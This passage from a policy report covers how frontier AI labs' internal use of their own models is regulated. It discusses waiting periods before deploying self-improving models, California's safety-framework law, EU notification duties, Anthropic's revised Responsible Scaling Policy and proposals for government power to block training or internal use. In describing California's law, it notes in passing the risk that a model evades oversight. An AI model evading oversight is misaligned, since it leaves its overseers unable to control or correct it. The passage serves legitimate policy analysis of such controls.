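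Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait plainly inadequate. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI started improving itself, which he considers optimistic. Even if each wait stopped all progress, six waits would add only 84 days. Lifland is more positive about waiting periods, partly because companies would gain practice using them, but he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. Amodei rejects a complete halt because he thinks it is infeasible and would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

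### Rules on internal use

American federal law does not require a lab to get permission before using its own model. Executive Order 14409 sets no conditions on internal use. The export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June affected internal use by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from both models, but it did not limit what the models could do on the company's systems.

California's law goes further by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks, as Anthropic explains in its account of how it complies. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and explain how the company reviews its precautions before using a model extensively. These developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The law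 requires a company to explain its decision but does not set a level of risk at which it must stop. In the EU, the duty to notify the Commission can also apply before launch, because the duty depends on the computing power used in training.

Company policies leave most of the decision to the company. In a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* dates that version to 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally. Nothing public suggests that the timing was deliberate. Anthropic did carry out its 24-hour check before wide internal use, but a company can change or drop such a check.

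Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the White House accord of September as voluntary too. The Paris Call does not specify when a developer must shut down a model it uses internally.

Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment each time a company begins training a new frontier model or using it internally, and to let the government block either step through a defined administrative process. Lifland supports giving the government this power because he does not trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. He also expects disputes over how officials use it, since nobody can yet measure these risks well enough to make the decision routine.
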